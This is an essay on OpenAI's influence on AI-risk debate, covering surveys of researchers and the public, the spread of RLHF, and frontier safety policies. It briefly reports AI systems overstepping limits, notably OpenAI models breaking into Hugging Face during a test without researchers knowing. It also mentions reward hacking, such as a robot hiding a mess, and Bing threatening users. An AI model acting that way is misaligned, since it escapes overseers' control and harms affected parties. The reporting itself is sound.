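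Many people in the field still found the topic embarrassing. Müller and Bostrom wrote that some people ignored it or considered it science fiction. In their questionnaire they avoided terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" because they feared loaded words would bias the answers. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

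### From the founders' letter to GPT-2

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show that in June he planned to hold back his letter on regulation until the lab was under way. He wanted to present it as the thoughts of someone now building the technology, and he suspected that more people would then be willing to support it. In November Brockman told Musk that he wanted the lab to "shift the dialog" towards humanity winning rather than any one company.

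The founders left most of the danger out of the launch announcement. In the opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman exchanged three days before the launch, the only hazard is that a few people might control AI. The founders wanted to attract recruits and win public support, and a warning about extinction would probably have helped with neither.

OpenAI's founding did not end the ridicule either. In April 2016 a *New York Times* journalist asked Musk about Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical" and thought an AI catastrophe much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. Musk answered that every powerful technology is a double-edged sword, and that he and his colleagues had created OpenAI to keep AI's power widely distributed. Zuckerberg was still dismissing the danger in 2017.

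*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper from June 2016, probably did more to make the subject respectable among engineers. It mostly left superintelligence aside and described ordinary failures that researchers could study at once. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to, or hide a mess instead of cleaning it up if it was rewarded whenever it saw no mess. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Google Brain and only one, John Schulman, at OpenAI, though people often associate the paper with OpenAI. Dario Amodei, its first author, moved from Google to OpenAI soon afterwards.

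The Future of Life Institute also organised the next large step, a meeting at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The participants drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The meeting took place ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a victory that had done more than anything from OpenAI to convince people that AI was advancing quickly.

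OpenAI's own main contribution in these years was its Charter, published in April 2018. In it, the company said it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The Charter was new as persuasion because a leading lab was officially calling its own competition with other labs a danger. But the promise was weak, since OpenAI would decide which rivals counted as value-aligned.

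Ten months later OpenAI tried to persuade by example. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version and said people might use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Newspapers described the program as too dangerous to release. Many researchers were scornful. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Other critics objected that OpenAI had won enormous publicity while making its claims harder to check.

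OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had already trained and published a copy. The episode started a discussion about when researchers should withhold their work, but it also gave sceptics a lasting example of a false alarm. The alarm had been about spam and fake news, so it did little to make human extinction easier to discuss.

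### The spring of 2023

The argument about AI risk reached governments within a year of ChatGPT's release. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all labs to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and replied that this point had arrived. Musk, who had registered his own AI company two weeks earlier, signed the letter.

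Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. On 16 May, Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee and proposed a government agency that would license the most capable models. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said that he feared the industry might do significant harm to the world only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at the witness table, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear. Neither Altman nor the senator was ready to talk about extinction, even though Altman's own sentence had raised it.

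Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to overcome this. Hinton signed, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind among the signatories. After that, journalists could no longer accurately describe the fear as something only outsiders felt. Altman's signature helped make the fear respectable, but so did those of executives at two competitors.

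In November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### What researchers believed

Surveys can help show whether all this changed minds or only made people more willing to speak. Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, has led four surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine learning venues. The first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 conference authors in May and June 2016, and 352 replied. The invitation left out the subject so that people with strong views would not be more likely to answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey with similar questions, sent to 2,652 authors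 in late 2019, between Grace's first and second surveys. It received 524 replies.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, covers the fourth survey, which Grace's group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

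The researchers asked respondents to assume that machines will someday match people at most or all work, and to estimate the probability that the long-run result will be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). They also asked directly for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Year of survey | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | Extinction or disempowerment, asked directly |
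|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | mean 18% (170 people surveyed) | |
| 2016 | median 5% (352 people surveyed) | |
| 2019 | median 2% (373 answers) | |
| 2022 | median 5%, mean 14% (559 answers) | median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 answers) |
| 2023 | median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 answers) | median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
| December 2024 | | median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The first row comes from Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups, including the participants of two conferences they had organised or hosted. The 100 most-cited AI researchers were less worried, and the 29 who replied gave a catastrophe a mean probability of 8%. Going by that group alone, specialists thought a catastrophe about as likely before OpenAI existed as they did a decade later.

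The Charter and the GPT-2 affair fall between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and the median did not rise. Nor did ChatGPT raise it. The mean answer to the direct question went up by 0.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2023, and the standard error of that difference is

√(22.1² ÷ 149 + 23² ÷ 1,321) ≈ 1.9 points,

where 22.1 and 23 are the standard deviations of the answers in the two years. Any real change between about −3 and +4 points would fit. On the other question, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. That drop is too large to be chance, though Grace's group had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six. What did change after ChatGPT was the expected date. Researchers' forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from about 2060 to 2047 in a single year.

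The doubling of the median in 2024 overstates the change in responses. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half choose 10% or above. In 2023 between 41% and 51% did so, depending on the wording, and in 2024 it was 51%.

Researchers' priorities changed more than their estimates. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024, with most of the increase coming before the 2022 survey. OpenAI's arguments, *Concrete Problems*, the growing literature on bias in AI and donors' funding for safety research may each have contributed, but the surveys can't separate their effects.

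There are good reasons to treat the extinction numbers with caution. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. Portfolio cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended answer. That result is compatible with the extinction numbers, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake news. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that critics have misunderstood her methods, partly because she had described them too briefly.

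A confidential questionnaire also measures what people believe, whereas the Overton window concerns what they will say in public. In 2023 about 55% of the researchers who answered said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Some of them must also have given extinction a probability of 5% or more. A researcher who holds both views has little reason to speak up. OpenAI's arguments had not reached everyone either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many highly skilled machine learning experts had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety.

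### What the public believed

In April 2015, eight months before OpenAI's launch, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44% said they were very or somewhat worried. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, 55% said they were. Two polls are too few to tell how much of that 11-point rise came after ChatGPT's release.

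The Pew Research Center has asked more often, though about a milder feeling. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022, 52% in August 2023 and 50% in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and August 2023. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement came in the same period, so Pew's figures can't show whether people were reacting to the chatbot or to the warnings.

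By October 2025, the pollster YouGov had found that 53% of 1,770 American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) points out that in the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. It is easy to agree with a frightening statement in a poll, and few people seem to have changed their behaviour as a result.

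Experiments give better evidence on whether warnings themselves change minds. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three, with 10,800 participants, and showed some of them headlines about AI catastrophe. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the common complaint, repeated in *Scientific American*, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. A headline read during an experiment may affect people differently from years of coverage.

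A public discussion of AI risk at Harvard attracted people who were already alarmed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the discussion began, attendees' median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the 2023 survey.

### The lab's arguments, its product and other people's voices

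Between 2015 and 2022, before OpenAI had a famous product, neither researchers' estimates of the danger from AI nor Pew's measure of public concern rose. OpenAI's arguments alone therefore seem to have had little effect on opinion. They may have had more effect on a small number of people in AI and politics, which polls would not detect.

ChatGPT's fame mattered more, but mostly because it gave other people an audience. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and had no product to promote after he left Google. He had reached his view of AI risk partly because Google's own language model, PaLM, could explain why a joke was funny. He also told *The New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing. So OpenAI's arguments did not convert him, and he might have changed his mind without ChatGPT, but far fewer people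 would have heard about it if they had not spent the winter using ChatGPT.

The 2023 debate about AI risk probably needed both ChatGPT's fame and Hinton's authority, so the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. OpenAI's arguments seem more replaceable, since Bostrom, the Future of Life Institute and DeepMind's founders had already made nearly all of them.

### Are the warnings marketing?

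Critics say that lab leaders who warn of catastrophe are advertising their product, because a system that could end the world must be very powerful. GPT-2 is the best example, since few people outside the field would have heard of it if OpenAI had simply released it. Critics also say that the leaders want rules only rich companies can afford to follow. Ng said in October 2023 that large technology companies were promoting the fear of extinction to get regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. *Time* had reported in June that OpenAI lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high risk" category of the EU's AI law, while Altman called in public for regulation.

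Axios' *The death of AI idealism* quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the AI chiefs who issue apocalyptic warnings have "a god complex" and that the warnings are themselves dangerous. Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of their companies, so Huang has an interest too.

The leaders' defenders can point out that Legg and Altman both described the danger before they had anything to sell. Most of the worried researchers don't work for the labs. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in universities. The 2024 sample probably underrepresents the leading companies, which now publish less, yet its median estimate of the risk was 10%. If the fear were a sales technique, the labs would have had to convince thousands of academics who earn nothing from it.

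Employees have also said that their bosses are more frightened in private than in public. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing, "This is not a marketing stunt". He said that executives choose phrases that sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. By his account, the labs were understating the danger rather than exaggerating it for publicity.

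Altman's 2015 email supports both sides of the argument over whether talk of AI risk is marketing. He expressed his worry about AI privately to Musk, and in the same message he planned when a public letter would have the greatest effect. His later policy proposals are harder to defend. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for a licensing agency, but in May 2025, under an administration hostile to regulation, he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before releasing a model. Marketing doesn't explain why people in the labs believe what they do, but it is a much better explanation of when their leaders speak and which rules they ask for.

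### The reaction of 2025 and the alarm of 2026

Politicians turned against talk of AI risk in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, the successor to Bletchley, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. In October David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to capture its regulators, an official version of the charge that the labs' warnings were marketing. By warning about their own products, the labs had given opponents an easy way to dismiss the warnings. The American public remained concerned about AI, with Pew's figure for 2025 only two points below that of August 2023 and well above those of 2021 and 2022.

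AI risk was still an unwelcome subject in some official settings in the spring of 2026. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Judge Gonzalez Rogers stopped him from testifying further that AI could kill everyone, because extinction was outside the scope of the case.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. According to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but the weeks after the disclosure might be remembered as when their fears entered the public mind. The accident was another way OpenAI made the danger easier to discuss.

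Coxon's resignation followed in September. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that the dispute had caught the attention of many people outside the field. Hinton told the BBC that 10% did not seem unreasonable. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who led safety research at OpenAI before founding his own organisation, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slower pace.

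OpenAI also changed the debate in a less obvious way, because several of these speakers had authority from having worked there. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they are not a representative sample.

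Estimates of existential risk from AI are now common enough to appear in language models' answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question that researchers had been asked, and warns that the models' answers probably echo published polls of experts.

Researchers also seem more willing to ask for a slowdown, though the evidence is rough. In Grace's December 2024 survey, 34% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and another 34% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions of different people, so part of the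 increase may come from the wording.

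## Did safety practices spread from OpenAI and Anthropic to other labs?

Two safety practices are documented well enough to trace from company to company. One is RLHF, the training method behind ChatGPT, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed together. The other is the frontier safety policy, which Anthropic was the first lab to publish.

### How RLHF works

It is often easier to recognise good behaviour than to define it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings. So they showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program's behaviour and asked which clip was better. They trained a second program, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and trained the first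 to score well on those predictions. ChatGPT's training later used a reward model in the same way.

The reward model gives clips A and B the scores r(A) and r(B) and converts them into the probability that a person will prefer A:

P = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few careless answers would not distort the scores.

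The method needed little human work. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair, and between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback.

Language models have a similar problem, because a program that predicts the next word won't necessarily follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors.

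1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts, and OpenAI's proximal policy optimisation algorithm adjusted it towards answers with high predicted scores.

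Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but it was no less biased. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of the people who rate its answers, in this case mostly their contractors and themselves.

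### How the method reached other labs

The idea of training AI on human judgements was older than either lab. Paul Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, which had tested it only on much simpler tasks. Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought the approach impractical because human judgements were expensive, but his team showed that the cost could be low.

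"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had six authors, three from OpenAI and three from DeepMind, including DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. It came out sixteen months after Musk told his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. Neither lab copied RLHF from the other, and the fear that led to OpenAI's founding did not stop its researchers from working with researchers at DeepMind.

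After that, the method spread partly because its developers changed jobs. Jan Leike, one of the DeepMind authors, moved to OpenAI and co-led the InstructGPT team. Geoffrey Irving, who in 2018 had started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models, left for DeepMind. There he helped build Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, which DeepMind described in September 2022. Two of the three OpenAI authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, co-founded Anthropic. Meanwhile, Google used a related method for LaMDA. People rated the chatbot's answers, and the model learned to filter out candidates that would score badly.

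Meta trained its Llama 2 models with RLHF and published them in July 2023 with a long description of the process. By the following year researchers treated RLHF's three steps as standard. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, summarises the steps and lists several replacements for the reward model, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on people's choices.

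### Did RLHF speed up the race?

No one had to campaign for RLHF, because companies could see that users liked the results. Some people in AI safety regret it for the same reason. They argue that by making chatbots good enough to sell, safety researchers attracted money and competition that brought dangerous AI closer.

Christiano (2023) replied to this charge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, two months after ChatGPT's release. He had worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a first step. He expected simple human feedback to run into trouble with systems whose work people cannot judge, but thought researchers could hardly study such failures, or get others to take them seriously, until someone had built the simple version.

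He did not accept that he had sped up the race by much. Imitating good answers, as in the first of OpenAI's three steps, worked nearly as well as RLHF, so he thought RLHF did not yet matter much to profits. He argued that other companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable, and that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, making progress more abrupt once they found out. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including on early language models, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

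A critic of Christiano's view thought that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a free chatbot anyone could use, and that the public had not noticed how much the models had improved since 2020.

OpenAI tested part of this. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a version of GPT-3 that had only learned to imitate good answers, and contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time, a lead of about one point in the formula above. RLHF was clearly better than imitation alone, so Christiano's "nearly as well" seems too generous. But contractors had to choose the answer they found better even if the difference was slight, so the 73% doesn't show how many people would have ignored a chatbot trained without RLHF.

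The critic also cited Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which insulted and threatened some of its users in February 2023, as a sign of what happens without RLHF. However, he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

By the end of the exchange, Christiano and the critic agreed that $10 billion was only 2–5% of the critic's estimate of a year's investment in AI. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought very powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his estimate RLHF brought very powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. ChatGPT may have brought the first popular chatbot forward by three to 18 months. The estimates for very powerful AI are much smaller because it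 would come much later and depends on many other things.

Christiano's strongest argument is that someone else would have developed RLHF. The critic objected that no lab focused on capabilities, apart from Anthropic, had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. DeepMind's Sparrow is only a partial counterexample, because Irving had worked on the method at OpenAI. But the papers from 2012 and 2014, Google's work on LaMDA and the quick arrival of substitutes suggest that the field would soon have developed something like RLHF anyway.

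### From one safety policy to twelve

Most promises in a frontier safety policy are conditional. If tests show that a model could, for example, help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

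Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, but it did not come up with the idea alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR itself, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea.

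OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. The first edition of METR's comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), covered only those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

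By December 2025 four more companies had made the Seoul promise, and twelve of the twenty had published a policy. The nine that had newly published one were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI. IBM and Samsung had published documents on other aspects of AI safety.

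### What the newcomers left out

METR checked each policy for nine elements. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine.

| Element | Newcomers whose policy has it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 9 |
| Some form of oversight | 9 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 9 |
| Protection of model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 6 |
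| A timetable for testing | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests that try to draw out everything a model can do | 4 |

The newcomers mostly copied the least demanding promises, ones any software company might make, such as to filter misuse, appoint someone to oversee the policy and revise it. Far fewer said when they would stop developing a model, or committed to tests thorough enough to show that they should. Only Meta, G42 and Microsoft included all nine elements. Nvidia set conditions for halting development but no capability thresholds, so it is unclear what would trigger a halt. Cohere concentrated on harms such as malware and discrimination rather than catastrophes.

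METR's count is generous because it treats a vague clause the same as a strict one. The companies also differ in which dangers they cover. Most cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and many add the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### Who copied whom?

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a partial success, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The labs may instead have taken the same advice from METR, responded to governments, or each reached a sensible answer separately.

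Labs that developed their safety practices separately should agree where there is one sensible choice but differ in arbitrary details. Any lab that asked what could go wrong would probably think of biological weapons, so a shared concern with them proves little. Shared vocabulary is stronger evidence. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft rates dangers as low, medium, high or critical, the four grades that OpenAI used in its 2023 framework. These similarities are signs of copying, though shared consultants or staff could also have carried the terms between companies.

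The timing is weaker evidence that OpenAI imitated Anthropic. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic did, which is little time to notice a rival's policy, agree on a response and write it, so OpenAI had probably begun its own before Anthropic published. METR was already promoting such policies and could have influenced both labs. Google DeepMind published eight months after Anthropic, which was long enough to imitate Anthropic and OpenAI, but this was also four days before the Seoul summit opened, so the summit may have prompted it.

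Governments had been asking for such documents for some time. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would test their models before release. That autumn the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies ahead of the Bletchley summit. The Seoul signatories agreed to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI did so in the days before it opened, though xAI published only a draft. The deadline very likely influenced the timing.

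The best explanation combines several causes. METR and Anthropic supplied the form of the safety policies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made it respectable, and governments got other large companies to adopt it. Signing the Seoul commitments did not always lead to a policy, however, as the cases of Mistral AI and Zhipu AI show. In a race to the top, companies should also try to outdo earlier policies. Google DeepMind's longer list of dangers fits that pattern, but most of the newcomers promised less than the pioneers.

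The policies may have had their most lasting effect on the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them set their own thresholds. The law could spread the practice but also give companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a promise can now have legal consequences. Anthropic meets these requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

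### Did the rules bind?

A safety policy binds a company if it makes the company take on a burden it would otherwise have avoided. There is some evidence that Anthropic's did. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. The work required help from many departments with other priorities, and a company-wide rule made them cooperate. He is less sure the result was worth so much effort. He also worries that by concentrating on the theft of model weights, Anthropic neglected more ordinary security work.

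Karnofsky is defending a policy he rewrote, but he also admits faults in it, which makes his account more credible. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic did so because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

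In its original policy, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

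Anthropic gave three reasons. It had found its capability thresholds ambiguous, so crossing one would not persuade other companies or governments to act. Politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety. And a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers.

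According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the matching safeguards ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much. So Anthropic removed the pledge when it expected that keeping it would soon severely delay its development.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a policy that separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts will review some of these reports, although Anthropic said that its models at the time did not yet require outside review. The company lists three more revisions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

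Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some outsiders now considered the labs' safety commitments worthless, and he asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, wrote that he had never believed in the policy, though a reader of Mowshowitz's piece asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

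Karnofsky replies that the policies were never meant to bring about a voluntary pause. METR's first description of them, in 2023, included an exception for a company whose rivals rushed ahead, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments in that situation. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a firm promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier article about such policies that said, with no exception for rivals, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development".

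METR did include the escape clause, but a company that used it was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky doesn't think the risk of catastrophe from today's systems is high, and he now considers METR's wording too strong. Anthropic therefore has the freedom METR described without having to make that admission.

In April 2025, before Anthropic made its own rules depend on its rivals, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With such clauses, one careless company can lead other labs to loosen their rules. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses this "race to the bottom", in which every lab would be better off if all were careful but each expects the others not to be.

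The labs could address this by making such promises together, but Felstead warns that American competition authorities could see an agreement to pause as rivals conspiring to restrict output. The fear of prosecution alone may discourage such an agreement. Labs already cooperate in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which announced an agreement to share information in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year. Companies can copy a promise to test models without talking to one another, but a promise to stop is much harder to keep unless the others are bound by it too.

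### What outside graders found

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, grades AI companies on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the existential safety grades from the institute's summer 2025 index. They measure how well each company has prepared for systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Grade | Score | First frontier safety policy |
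|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | 1.0 | 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | D− | 0.77 | 2024 |
| OpenAI | F | 0.67 | 2023 |
| Meta | F | 0.33 | 2025 |
| xAI | F | 0.23 | 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | F | 0 | None by December 2025 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 | None by December 2025 |

The three labs that published policies first also have the highest scores, which is consistent with the idea that labs with policies prepare more seriously. But the comparison is partly circular, because the institute gives credit for a published strategy. The institute is independent of the labs but not neutral, since it campaigns for slower AI development. Even the best grade, given nearly two years after the first policy appeared, is a D. Outside graders have had to rely largely on what the labs choose to disclose, which may change if Anthropic and OpenAI let in the embedded evaluators they promised in September 2026.

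## What do models, experiments and earlier scientific races show about adding a competitor?

OpenAI's founders expected a second strong lab to make AI safer, while their critics say it made every lab hurry. Researchers can't rerun the past decade without OpenAI, but they can model a simplified race and calculate how the others respond when a competitor is added. They can also run such a race with volunteers, or study what happened in other sciences when a rival entered the field. The results differ, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what a newcomer brings.

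### A race in which carelessness pays

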